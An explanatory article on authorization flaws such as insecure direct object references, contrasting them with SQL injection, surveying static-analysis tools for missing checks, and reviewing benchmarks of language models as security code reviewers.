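# Authorization flaws and AI code review: what language models miss, why, and how far their approval can be trusted

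## What an authorization flaw is and why the code alone may not show it

A web application is a program on a server that answers requests from browsers, phone apps and other programs. An endpoint, which some papers call a route, is the function that answers one kind of request, such as a request for a particular invoice. Programmers usually change the application through pull requests, which are proposed sets of edits. In code review, somebody other than the author reads the edits and either approves them or asks for corrections. Both the author and the reviewer may now be language models.

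An authorization flaw is a defect in code that gives a user something the application never meant that user to have, such as another customer's invoice. It is also called broken access control. Authorization means deciding whether a known user may perform a given action on a given object. Authentication comes earlier and establishes who the user is, typically by a password. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) pictures a wall around every object worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard needs a reliable way to identify users and some way of knowing which users may enter. A login page identifies users but does not give the guard a list of who may enter.

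### Two endpoints behind one login check

An example adapted from *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. An accounting application stores invoices, and each invoice belongs to one customer account. Two endpoints in the same file handle invoices, and both begin with the same check, which rejects anyone who has not logged in.

The search endpoint takes some text from the user and looks for invoices whose memo contains it. To do so it pastes the text into a command in SQL, the language in which most applications query their databases:

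```
db.execute(f"SELECT ... WHERE memo LIKE '%{text}%'")
```

The pasted text becomes part of the command, so a user can change the command itself and not only the words to look for. This is SQL injection. The repair sends the command and the text to the database separately, and the database then treats the text purely as data:

```
db.execute("SELECT ... WHERE memo LIKE ?", ["%" + text + "%"])
```

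The invoice endpoint takes an invoice number from the web address and returns the invoice that has it:

```
Invoice.query.filter(Invoice.id == number).first()
```

Nothing in this line is open to injection. But the query selects by number alone, and the login check passes for every customer, so any customer can read any invoice by supplying its number. The repair adds one condition:

```
Invoice.query.filter(Invoice.id == number,
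                     Invoice.account_id == current_user.account_id).first()
```

Specialists call this kind of flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). In an API, an interface meant for other programs, they tend to call it broken object-level authorization (BOLA).

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains, has an almost identical example in *CWE-639*. The query there already keeps command and data separate, but the code displays whichever invoice the request names. The application's own screens list only the current user's invoices, so the developer never considered that a request might carry some other number. Preventing injection and checking ownership are independent protections. The repaired search endpoint is now safe from injection, but whether it returns only the caller's own invoices depends on the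 rest of the query, which the sketch above leaves out.

### The same code in another application

Now suppose a small firm runs the same software for its own staff, and every employee may read all the invoices. The injection in the search endpoint is still a flaw, but the invoice endpoint is correct as first written. The extra condition that fixed it for the accounting application would be a bug here, because it would hide invoices from employees who are allowed to see them.

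Duarte and colleagues use this contrast to explain why the two flaws require different kinds of knowledge. To prevent injection, user input may reach a query only in a form that cannot alter it. That rule holds in every application, so it can be written once for a whole language, which makes SQL injection a pattern flaw. A static analyzer, which searches source code by fixed rules without running it, can find the flaw by following user input through the code (taint analysis). The invoice endpoint breaks a rule that is specific to one application.

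Such a rule is the application's policy. Duarte and colleagues write it as a relation, here permitted(user, object), which is true when the user may act on the object. In the accounting application, permitted(user, invoice) is true when the user and the invoice belong to the same account. In the small firm, it is true for every employee and every invoice. An endpoint has an authorization flaw when it lets a user act on an object for which the relation is false, so the same code can be flawed under one policy and sound under another. If users may read some objects that they may not change, the relation must also take the action as an argument.

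The policy may be written in a design document or a permissions file, or known only to the people who ordered the software. The code offers clues. An account field on every invoice suggests that invoices have owners, though the field might exist only for billing. If twenty neighbouring endpoints filter by account, the one that does not is suspect. But a reviewer who flags every endpoint without an authorization check will often be wrong, because some functions are open to any user by design, according to MITRE's *CWE-862*.

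### Complete mediation, and how checks fail

Saltzer and Schroeder called the general requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They described it as the primary underpinning of a protection system and added that it forces a system-wide view that includes recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also explained that violations survive for so long because ordinary use rarely includes attempts at improper access, so nobody notices an unwanted path. The flawed endpoint works correctly for a customer who opens only her own invoices, and a test that does the same will pass.

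*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns the principle into a definition for a single endpoint. The definition covers only the objects that a request selects, for instance by a number in the address. On every path through the code, a check must establish the caller's authority over the object before an access takes effect. The paper ranks authority as none, read, write and full. Reading an object takes read authority, and changing, deleting or creating one takes at least write authority. The check must meet four conditions, and each of them fails in practice. The examples in the right-hand column apply those failures to the invoice application.

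| The check must | A failure in the invoice application |
|---|---|
| act for the logged-in caller | The code compares the invoice's account with an account number that the request itself supplied. |
| concern the object that the code accesses | The code confirms that the caller owns some other record, then returns the invoice. |
| end the request when it fails | The code notes the mismatch in a log and returns the invoice anyway. |
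| be strong enough for the action | The code asks for permission to view the invoice, then deletes it. |

The order of steps matters too. A change takes effect at the statement that makes it, so the check has to come before that statement. A read takes effect only when data leaves the endpoint, so code that fetches an invoice, compares its owner with the caller and only then responds is correct by this definition.

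Authorization checks also take many forms. Yang and colleagues list owner comparisons, queries that filter by owner, calls to a permission function, role requirements on the whole endpoint, and checks on a parent object that its children inherit, as when access to a project brings access to its issues. Any of these may be in a different file from the endpoint. Reporting a missing check therefore means making a claim about the whole application, and a reviewer who sees only the edited lines of a pull request may see neither the policy nor the check.

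### Categories and rankings

Researchers usually label authorization flaws with one of three CWE numbers. CWE-862, missing authorization, covers software that performs no authorization check when someone attempts an action. MITRE's *CWE-863*, incorrect authorization, covers software that performs the check incorrectly. Its example is a medical-records application that trusts a role stored in a browser cookie, which the user can change. CWE-639 covers cases where a user gets access to another user's record by changing the key that identifies it.

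The CWE classes for authorization flaws overlap. MITRE files CWE-639 under CWE-863, the class for faulty checks, although the invoice code in its example contains no ownership check. Its entry for CWE-862 describes a message board with the same flaw as the invoice endpoint: it verifies the login and then displays any private message by number. Two careful people could therefore give the same flaw different CWE numbers, which makes any count of flaws by CWE class uncertain.

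The best-known ranking of web risks is the Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The current edition (OWASP, 2025) puts broken access control first, as in 2021, and injection fifth, down from third. On average, 3.73% of the applications in the contributed data had at least one of the 40 CWE weaknesses in the access-control category. That category is wider than authorization flaws and now includes server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. But the percentage may be too low, since OWASP describes the data as largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically.

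MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks individual weaknesses instead of broad categories. SQL injection is second, ahead of all three authorization classes. Missing authorization is fourth, up from ninth a year earlier, incorrect authorization is 17th, and CWE-639 is 24th.

### The OpenReview exposure

Many machine-learning conferences run anonymous peer review on a platform called OpenReview. On 27 November 2025, the organizers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned of a bug in OpenReview's API that could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee each paper. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* reports that by then malicious actors had collected the details of more than ten thousand submissions and circulated them. One person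 posted public comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers. Outsiders harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes.

The organizers froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, and gave every paper a new area chair. They went back that far because the flaw dated to three weeks before the mass collection, according to ICLR's later *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, and improper pressure could have begun at any point in between.

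ICLR wrote only of a bug and an exploit, but Duarte and colleagues classify the incident as broken access control, and it fits the definition well. A reviewer's name is ordinary data that a journal with signed reviews prints on purpose. Its release was a failure here only because the conference's policy was to keep reviewers anonymous.

A smaller case is even more like the invoice endpoint. In January 2026 an attacker downloaded about 500 papers that other authors had submitted to a computer-security conference through HotCRP, another reviewing system. According to *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026), the flaw let any author fetch the documents of any submission. Kohler, who runs the service, traced the flaw to an October 2025 code change and has fixed it.

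### How to measure a reviewer

Suppose an application has 100 endpoints, 10 of which have an authorization flaw. A reviewer reports 12 endpoints as flawed and is right about 6.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the real flaws that the reviewer reports | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Precision | Share of the reports that are real flaws | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.55 |
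| False alarms | Reports of a flaw in code that does not have it | 6, among 90 sound endpoints |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A reviewer who reported all 100 endpoints would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

Precision depends heavily on how common flaws are in the test. If the same reviewer checks 50 flawed and 50 sound endpoints, and as before catches 60% of the flaws and raises one false alarm for every 15 sound endpoints, its precision rises from 50% to 90%. This makes precision hard to compare between tests with different proportions of flawed code. Recall is also hard to measure, because outside artificial tests nobody has a complete list of an application's flaws. Researchers measure it against recorded flaws instead, so a correct report of an unknown flaw can be counted as a false alarm until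 somebody verifies it.

A paired test prevents a reviewer from scoring well just by flagging most of the code it sees. The reviewer is given the flawed and repaired versions of the same code, and it passes only if it flags the flawed version and not the repaired one. Suppose it reviews the 10 flawed endpoints and their repaired versions. If it flags 6 of the flawed versions but also flags the repairs for 2 of those, it passes 4 of the 10 pairs. Flagging everything would pass none, and tossing a coin for each version would pass a quarter of the pairs on average.

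The test suits authorization flaws because the two versions often differ by very little. In the invoice endpoint, they differ only in one comparison of accounts, so a reviewer that reacts only to a record being fetched by its number will flag both versions and fail. But if the researchers supply only that endpoint, a pass doesn't show whether the reviewer would have opened the file in an application with hundreds of others.

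## What static analysis learned about missing checks

Researchers built tools to find missing authorization checks long before language models could review code. The main difficulty, as with the invoice endpoint, was that the tools had the code but not the authorization policy. Tools that look for injection flaws do not have this difficulty.

### Taint analysis

Taint analysis treats data from users as contaminated and follows it through the program. The analysis takes four steps on the accounting application's search endpoint.

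1. The analyzer marks every source, meaning a statement that reads something a user controls. Here that is the statement that takes the search text from the request.
2. It follows the path of the marked value. Anything the program computes from the value gets the mark too, including a database command with the search text pasted into it.
3. It removes the mark if the value passes through a sanitizer, a function that makes it harmless. Converting the text to a whole number would have this effect, because a number cannot contain SQL.
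4. It reports a flaw if a marked value reaches a sink, an operation that must not receive one. Here the sink is the part of `db.execute` that holds the command.

In the repaired endpoint the text never reaches the sink, so the analyzer reports nothing.

None of these steps requires knowing what an invoice is or who may see one. Experts list the sources, sanitizers and sinks once for a language and its libraries, and Duarte and colleagues point out that the same lists then apply to every application in that language. Writing the lists takes skill, and people still have to review the alerts, but nobody has to find out what the application is for.

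### Why a missing check has no such definition

*RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) gives an example of a flaw that taint analysis cannot detect. A piece of code deletes the table of all users, and only an administrator should be able to run it. The database command is a fixed string that contains no user input. Taint analysis follows marked user input into commands, so it has nothing to follow here and cannot detect that the programmer forgot to check who is running the code.

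In the invoice endpoint, the invoice number comes from the web address, so user input reaches both the flawed query and the repaired one. A rule against such flows would flag every endpoint that fetches a record by its number.

A rule could instead require a check before every sensitive operation, but the analyzer must then be able to recognize one. This was easy in Java's standard library, because the checks were calls to one known class. Son and colleagues show three PHP applications whose checks share no such class. One tests whether two constants exist, another calls a function named `isAdmin`, and the third looks for a membership entry in the session data. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analyzers, have rules for the standard checks of particular frameworks. Such a rule can establish that a check is present, but not that it is the right one for the object. Neither tool reported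 any of the 30 published flaws on which Duarte and colleagues tested them.

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with two functions. For any request q, P(q) is the decision the policy requires, allow or deny, and P_impl(q) is the decision the code makes. A flaw is a request for which P(q) is deny but P_impl(q) is allow. An analyzer can work out P_impl from the source code. P is harder to determine because developers rarely document it, and the code is often the only record. But a tool that assumed P matched the code would find no flaws, since the two functions would be identical. Researchers therefore tried to get P from three other sources: developers, similar code, and general models of how applications work.

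### Policies that developers write

The most direct solution is to write the policy in a form that a tool can read. *AutoISES* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2008) describes early tools for the Linux kernel that worked this way. Researchers listed by hand the types of kernel data that needed protection, and the tools verified that a check came before any access to that data.

These tools found some real vulnerabilities, but their specifications were coarse. The tools raised false alarms about fields in a file record that need no protection. The specifications also didn't state which check belonged to which operation. Reading a file and mapping it into memory require different checks, and code that used the wrong one could pass. A more detailed specification would solve both problems, but someone has to write it and keep it correct as the software changes. Tan and colleagues add that production software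 seldom has one.

*Derailer* (Near and Jackson, 2014) requires less of the developer. The tool lists the ways a web application can expose data, with the conditions that apply to each, and the user marks every condition as security-related or not. These answers serve as a specification, which the tool uses to highlight exposures that lack a security check. In a large set of student projects, it found bugs that human reviewers had missed. Part of the gain may have come from making someone decide what the rules were.

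### Policies inferred from similar code

*Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) proposed a way to find errors without knowing a program's rules in advance. If two pieces of code contradict each other, one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. For example, a function contains a contradiction if it uses a pointer and only afterwards tests whether it is null. An operation without an authorization check contradicts nothing by itself, so it has to be compared with similar code. If nearly all similar code makes the check, the exception is probably a mistake.

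One of their rule templates asks whether security check Y protects operation X. The tool counts the places where X occurs, n, and the places where Y comes before it, e. It then ranks the exceptions by

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is usually 0.9. The score is the distance between the observed share and 90%, measured in standard errors. It rises with the share of code that makes the check and, above 90%, with the number of examples. A person reads the exceptions from the top of the list and stops when false alarms become too common. With six checkers built on these ideas, Engler and colleagues found hundreds of errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems.

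Tan and colleagues applied the majority argument to authorization in Linux and in Xen, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. Their tool, AutoISES, takes the names of the check functions, which developers usually document, and infers what each one protects. It identifies an operation by the data accessed, because the same operation can appear in functions with different names. For example, Linux has many functions that read and write files, but they all access the same 22 items of kernel data. If kernel code usually calls a particular check before such a group of accesses, AutoISES infers a rule that the check is required there.

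AutoISES inferred 84 rules, and its reports revealed eight violations, seven of which the developers confirmed. Five were exploitable, and the other three broke the convention but did not necessarily expose anything. Six of the eight came from the tool's eight most serious reports, and the other two came from a manual inspection of 28 of its 293 weaker warnings. In one false alarm, a system call lacked the check, but programs could use that call only after another call that performed it. AutoISES did not verify that a check concerned the same object as the access, so code that checked one file and opened another would pass. It also could infer nothing from a check function that no code called.

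RoleCast, the tool that Son and colleagues built for web applications, looks for missing checks without starting from a list of check functions. They noticed that a failed check usually ends the request within a few statements, while a successful one leads to much more code. RoleCast looks for branches with this pattern before database writes and records which variables they test. It then uses the application's file structure to divide the code into roles, such as administrator and ordinary user, because different roles need different checks. If at least half of the paths within a role test a variable, RoleCast treats that test as required and reports the paths that omit it.

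RoleCast found 13 previously unreported vulnerabilities in 11 PHP and JSP applications. It raised three false alarms, compared with the 34 it would have raised without the division into roles. One of the three came from a news application that increments an article's view counter when somebody reads the article. Most other writes in that role required a login, but this one did not need one.

Son and colleagues could not measure recall, and they accepted two large gaps in RoleCast's coverage. RoleCast records which variables a check tests but not how, so it misses checks that test the right variable incorrectly. It also ignores database reads, because applications leave many of them open on purpose. For example, a login page has to read the stored password before it knows who the user is. The invoice endpoint only reads, so RoleCast would not report it. Ignoring reads would be a serious limitation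 today, because 82 of the 112 new flaws that Yang and colleagues found in 2026 allowed unauthorized reading.

*Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Sun, Xu and Su, 2011) also used differences between roles. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, MACE (2014) compares the authorization context of a database query across the paths that lead to it. *ACMiner* (Gorski, Andow and colleagues, 2019) looked for inconsistent checks in Android 7.1.1 and identified 28 vulnerabilities caused by missing checks.

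### When every endpoint omits the check

The majority argument works only if correct code outnumbers flawed code. Suppose the accounting application has ten endpoints that change invoices, and all ten should compare the invoice's account with the caller's. The table applies the formula from Engler and colleagues to different versions of this application, starting with a larger one.

| Endpoints that compare accounts | Score z | What stands out |
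|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 3.0 | The one endpoint without the check |
| 9 of 10 | 0 | The one endpoint without the check, but less clearly |
| 5 of 10 | −4.2 | Neither group |
| 1 of 10 | −8.4 | The one endpoint with the check |
| 0 of 10 | −9.5 | Nothing |

If nine of ten endpoints have the check, the score is zero because 90% is exactly the formula's expected share. A small application therefore provides only weak evidence, even when most of it is correct. If only one of ten has the check, the endpoint that looks odd is the only correct one. RoleCast uses a threshold, so its results change abruptly. If five of the ten endpoints test the account, it reports the other five. If only four do, the account no longer counts as a required check, and the tool doesn't report the other six for omitting it.

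Engler and colleagues openly assumed that "programmers are usually right," and Tan and colleagues likewise assumed reasonably mature code that is mostly correct. This is plausible for Linux because hundreds or thousands of people wrote it and their mistakes are partly independent. Ten endpoints by one author are less independent. Suppose each endpoint has a one-in-ten chance of lacking the check. The chance that all ten lack it is one in ten billion if the mistakes are independent, but one in ten if the author decides once and repeats the decision.

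This suggests that comparison with similar code would fail when an application's author, human or model, omits the same check everywhere, and that having more endpoints to compare would not help. This is an inference from how the tools work, and none of the evaluations above set out to test it.

Yang and colleagues' detector, FLINT, has a language model propose which checks protect an endpoint and a separate program verify them. They ran it on 41 endpoints with known flaws and on the 227 other endpoints in the same files. FLINT put 37 of these neighbours in its most suspect category, and the researchers found that 24 of them repeated the flaw already known from their file. This shows that the same mistake can recur within a file, but 24 in 37 is not the rate for all the neighbours, because FLINT had selected the 37 as suspect. FLINT can also compare an endpoint with its neighbours. Of the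 41 known flaws, this comparison caught only one that FLINT missed without it, but it also led to a new flaw that the developers of the chat platform Mattermost have confirmed.

The older tools had partial remedies. RoleCast reports any file that writes to the database without testing any candidate variable. In one small blog application, it found no such test before any of the three writes and reported vulnerabilities, even though it had no checked writes to compare them with. This rule helps only if the developer has left out every kind of check. It would not apply to the accounting application, where each endpoint at least requires a login.

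In *A Security Policy Oracle*, Srivastava, Bond and colleagues (2011) compared independent implementations of the same Java library functions to find differences in the permissions each one checks. This can reveal a check that is missing throughout one implementation, as long as another has it. Most web applications, however, have no independent implementation to compare against.

### Fixed models of ownership and roles

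A tool can also have a built-in model of a normal policy. Near and Jackson's *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications* (2016) catalogues seven patterns that cover the usual cases. For example, owners may read and change what they own, anyone may read public objects, users may change only their own profiles, and administrators may do everything.

The user of their tool, SPACE, maps the application's data types to the types in the catalogue, for example by specifying that a blog post has an owner and which field identifies that owner. SPACE's developers took 15 to 25 minutes per application to do this. SPACE then works out the conditions under which the code lets a request read or write each kind of data. If the code allows access that no pattern permits, SPACE reports a bug. The catalogue supplies what Liu and colleagues call P.

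Near and Jackson took the 50 most-watched Ruby on Rails applications on GitHub, 30 of which had access control. SPACE found 23 previously unknown bugs in eight of those 30, with 10 false alarms. Ten of the bugs were missing login checks and five were ownership violations. Near and Jackson note that their sample included abandoned and toy projects, which may have more elementary mistakes than commercial software.

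One of the applications was a simple blogging platform where users were supposed to edit only their own posts. Its developers had forgotten to enforce that rule anywhere in the code. Near and Jackson say such bugs are hard to find with Derailer, which looks for departures from an otherwise uniform rule. SPACE could find this one because the ownership rule came from the catalogue and did not depend on any other part of the application being correct.

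SPACE makes mistakes where a policy is unusual. All ten false alarms concerned a field whose rule differed from the rest of its record. A photo manager, for example, let users leave feedback on other people's photos but change nothing else about them. Near and Jackson attribute these alarms to their decision to keep the task simple for SPACE's users, and expect that a more detailed description of the data would remove them. SPACE can also miss flaws where the policy is stricter than usual. If a shop wanted to hide customers' card numbers even from its administrators, SPACE would accept code that showed administrators the numbers. Near and Jackson looked for evidence of such policies in their sample and found none.

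Later tools inferred more of the model from the database. BolaRay (2024) derives authorization models from the SQL in PHP applications, and MOCGuard (2025) looks for missing owner checks across Java code and SQL. Yang and colleagues consider such detectors precise as long as their model of the data fits the application. Such a detector would raise a false alarm at the small firm, where the account field does not limit who may read an invoice.

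### Testing with two accounts

Testers can also examine the running application instead of its code. They repeat one account's requests under another account and compare the responses. If the second customer receives the first customer's invoice, testers have observed the access directly and don't need to find or interpret the check in the code.

Duarte and colleagues list what dynamic testing requires: a working installation, an account for every role, and a way to get the application into the state where each check runs. Data has to exist before a test can request it, and some endpoints respond only after several earlier steps. The test covers only the endpoints it exercises, so a clean result is no evidence about the rest. According to Son and colleagues, dynamic methods are more likely to miss flaws, while static methods are more likely to raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues combined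 the two. They found their 112 new flaws by analyzing source code, then confirmed each one on a local installation with two low-privilege accounts.

Even then, comparing the responses shows only that both users have access. Someone has to consult the policy to decide whether that is a flaw.

### Reviewing code without the policy

Any reviewer, human or machine, who has the code but no statement of the policy has to assume one, and can base it on the surrounding code or on what similar applications usually do. This history suggests that doing so should work best when one endpoint lacks a check that its neighbours make, or when the code breaks a common rule such as ownership. Deliberate exceptions should cause false alarms. The reviewer is likely to miss a flaw if the whole application omits the check and the rule is too unusual to guess.

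A language model can use more evidence than the older tools could. Liu and colleagues expect models to infer the intended policy from variable names, comments and related modules, and to draw on the many access-control designs in their training data. In effect, this combines the majority argument with a much larger version of Near and Jackson's catalogue. Comparing parts of an application with each other would not reveal a check that is missing from all of them, but a model could find the omission if its training data shows that invoices, for example, are normally private.

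But this knowledge is only about what is normal. A reviewer who sees only the code must judge the invoice endpoint the same way for the accounting application and the small firm, and will be wrong about one of them. The reviewer cannot avoid this error by reasoning better about the code, but could avoid it if given one sentence stating who may read an invoice.

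## Experiments that compare kinds of flaw

To compare authorization flaws with pattern flaws, an experiment has to test the same model on both kinds, with the same instructions and scoring. Some recent experiments contain only pattern flaws. For example, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) covers SQL injection, command injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting, all of which suit taint analysis. In path traversal, user input decides which file the application opens. In cross-site scripting, user input becomes part of a web page and can run as a program in another user's browser.

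The experiments below that include both kinds of flaw found no consistent gap between them. Depending on the experiment and the model, results for access control were slightly worse than, equal to, or better than results for the pattern flaw tested alongside it. None of these experiments is good enough to measure the difference reliably.

### Early results near chance

*LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 studies from 2019 to 2024. Most of the datasets consisted of single functions or files, usually in C or C++. Models were most accurate on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Few studies looked at flaws in an application's logic.

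Paired tests from this period gave poor results. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. In a 2024 experiment by Ding and colleagues, GPT-4 passed about 13% of the pairs, fewer than random guessing would have. It flagged both the flawed and the repaired version in 54% of the pairs. Steenhoek and colleagues, also in 2024, tested models up to GPT-4 Turbo and found accuracies between 50% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The models performed close to randomly on every type of flaw.

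These results provide little evidence about authorization. If a model is guessing on everything, its scores cannot show which kind of flaw is harder for it. The models are also several generations old.

### Supplying the surrounding code

In April 2025 Li and colleagues argued that the tests were partly to blame. One of their examples is a C function that gets memory from a helper function and then writes to it. GPT-4o flagged the repaired version because the helper might fail and return nothing, which would make the write go wrong. That objection would be fair for an ordinary helper, but this one ends the program when it fails. The test did not include the helper's code, so a human expert could not have known this either.

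Their framework, CORRECT, gives the model more to work with and examines its reasons:

1. It takes a flawed function and its repaired version, and adds the functions they call, two levels deep, with the relevant type definitions and global variables.
2. It describes the class of flaw to look for and marks the lines that matter.
3. The model explains its reasoning and gives a verdict.
4. GPT-4o compares the explanation with the record of the real flaw. A verdict of "flawed" earns credit only if the explanation includes the real cause.

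If the model reports an unrelated problem in the repaired version, the framework prompts it to ignore that problem and check again, up to four times. The framework counts a false alarm only if the model eventually reports the flaw that the developers already fixed.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 pairs. Most models were 50% to 55% accurate when they were given only the function and scored conventionally. With the added code and the new scoring, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and passed 37% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Its precision was close to 0.8, but it missed about half of the flaws.

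This comparison overstates the effect of the added code, because the scoring changed too. Conventional scoring counts any complaint about a repaired function as a false alarm. The test is also easier than a real review, because the model knows to look for improper access control at a marked line, which is much of what a reviewer would have to discover.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Reliably Detect Vulnerabilities in JavaScript*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they gave the model more code. GPT-5's F1 fell from 38.4% on snippets to 32.1% on projects. Recall was 28% in both cases, but precision fell from 61% to 37%, so the extra code led to more false alarms without revealing more of the known flaws.

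The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues used a known flaw to select the code that bore on it, while Fei and colleagues left the model to work out what was relevant, as a real reviewer must. The projects were not necessarily large, since the cost estimate in the JavaScript study allows for only about 5,000 tokens of code per project, or a few hundred lines.

### Scores by kind of flaw

CORRECT groups its 400 pairs by the top-level classes of the CWE catalogue. The table gives the highest F1 among the 13 models for each of the six common classes.

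| Class of flaw | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Incorrect calculation (CWE-682), such as integer overflow | 0.713 |
| Improper control of a resource (CWE-664), such as reading past the end of a buffer | 0.700 |
| Insufficient control-flow management (CWE-691), such as infinite loops | 0.681 |
| Poor adherence to coding standards (CWE-710), such as using a null pointer | 0.667 |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 0.605 |
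| Improper neutralization (CWE-707), which includes injection | 0.605 |

Access control and the class that contains injection both score about 0.1 below the best class. A general rule can describe injection, so its lower score doesn't fit the simple explanation that models are good at such flaws and bad at flaws that depend on the application. Li and colleagues describe the four higher-scoring classes as having simpler, fixed patterns, and the two lower-scoring ones as tied to complex application scenarios. Larger models did clearly better on the four higher-scoring classes, but size made no significant difference on the other two.

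The figures are only a rough guide to web applications. CWE-284 includes authentication as well as authorization. Each of the six classes has just 50 pairs, so chance could account for part of a 0.1 difference. The examples are C code, and the program that traced the function calls works on C. An access-control flaw in a C program may be very different from the one in the invoice endpoint.

The added code also came without any statement of policy. Li and colleagues left out postconditions, the conditions that must hold after a function has run, partly because whether a broken postcondition is a flaw often depends on what the developers expected. They found that this mattered in only 2 of the 50 fixes they inspected, but authorization raises the same difficulty.

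In *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent*, Cázares (2026) compared an access control flaw with a pattern flaw that is easier to detect. He expected "syntactic" flaws, which are visible in the text of a line, to be the easiest to detect, followed by "contextual" and then "semantic" ones. The syntactic example was hardcoded credentials, such as a password written into the source code. The contextual example was IDOR, the access control flaw, and the semantic example was the N+1 query, in which a program queries the database again for every item in a list. The models received short synthetic snippets and no hints.

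| Model | F1, hardcoded credentials | F1, access control | F1, N+1 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.9% | 85.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 72.7% |

Only GPT-OSS-120B fully follows the predicted order. Its score drops steeply at the end, on N+1 queries, which make a program slow but are not a security flaw. Its scores on the two security flaws differ by one snippet. It caught all ten cases of hardcoded credentials and nine of the ten access-control flaws, with two false alarms in each set. Llama did better on access control than on hardcoded credentials. Gemma had perfect scores on both, but on 16 snippets per flaw because some of its requests timed out.

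Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the snippets, so scores like these may not carry over to real code. Cázares also tested the models on 30 fragments from real Python projects, half of them vulnerable to SQL injection. GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 61.5% and Gemma 44.4%. When he added a page of advice on recognizing the flaw, both scores fell. He did not test access control on real code.

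Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test of two coding agents on 11 real open-source Python applications. Semgrep, which makes the static analyzer of the same name, gave both agents the same instructions for finding six kinds of flaw. Its researchers then reviewed all 445 reports by hand and tested most of the IDOR reports on running software. The table shows how many reports were right.

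| Kind of flaw | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Codex with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Auth bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |

This result makes authorization a relative strength for Claude Code. Semgrep concluded that the agent used context well but lost track of data as it moved between functions and files, which taint analysis is good at following.

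That conclusion depends heavily on one application, where all ten of Claude Code's IDOR reports were right. In the other ten applications, only 3 of 49 (6%) were right, about the same rate as for SQL injection. The percentages also measure precision, which tends to be low when flaws are rare, and mature web applications may have very few SQL injection flaws left to find. Semgrep could not measure recall. The instructions also made false alarms more likely, because they always included the claim that somebody had reported several flaws of the kind the agent was looking for.

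In a 2026 benchmark by Semgrep, recall for IDOR was 13.9% for Claude Security running Anthropic's Mythos model, 11.3% for OpenAI's Codex Security, and 59.9% for Semgrep's own product. The benchmark labels only IDOR, so the first two figures may be low because those tools have difficulty finding flaws of any kind.

Models' accuracy also varies widely from one pattern flaw to another. In *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, Kaushik, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a snippet contained a particular flaw. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were right 82% to 84% of the time on SQL injection. On cross-site scripting, GPT-4o mini was right 46% of the time, which rose to more than 75% when the researchers included one flawed and one sound example. The study has no authorization flaws, and its models were old by the time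 it appeared in September 2026. But with a 36-point gap between two pattern flaws, models could look weak or strong on authorization depending on which of the two it is compared with.

### When an analyzer supplies the answers

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications. The only reference answers were the 44 flaws reported in these applications by Snyk Code, a static analyzer that their employer, Snyk, sells. A model got credit for reporting the same type of flaw, even if it named the wrong file or line.

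Measured this way, every configuration had a recall of 100% on SQL injection, command injection and code injection. Recall was 50% to 53% on path traversal and 8% to 48% on missing resource limits. Tal and colleagues observed that models reported a few examples of a repeated flaw and failed to list the rest. A review of an application that omits the same authorization check from many endpoints would also need to list them all, although the benchmark did not test this.

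The benchmark has no recall figure for IDOR because Snyk Code reported no IDOR, so the reference answers contain none. The Claude models made about 12 IDOR reports in 250 runs, or 0 to 0.10 per run depending on the configuration. The benchmark counts these reports as unmatched, so they lower a model's precision whether or not they are right. Nobody established how many IDOR flaws the applications had, so the low count doesn't show that the models were bad at finding them.

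Two reports of SQL injection show how the reference answers can mislead. In one application, all 25 runs reported an injection that was not among the answers. Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right and that Snyk Code has a gap in what it detects. In another application, all 25 runs raised a false alarm about a function that only prints text and never contacts a database. The benchmark counted both reports in the same way.

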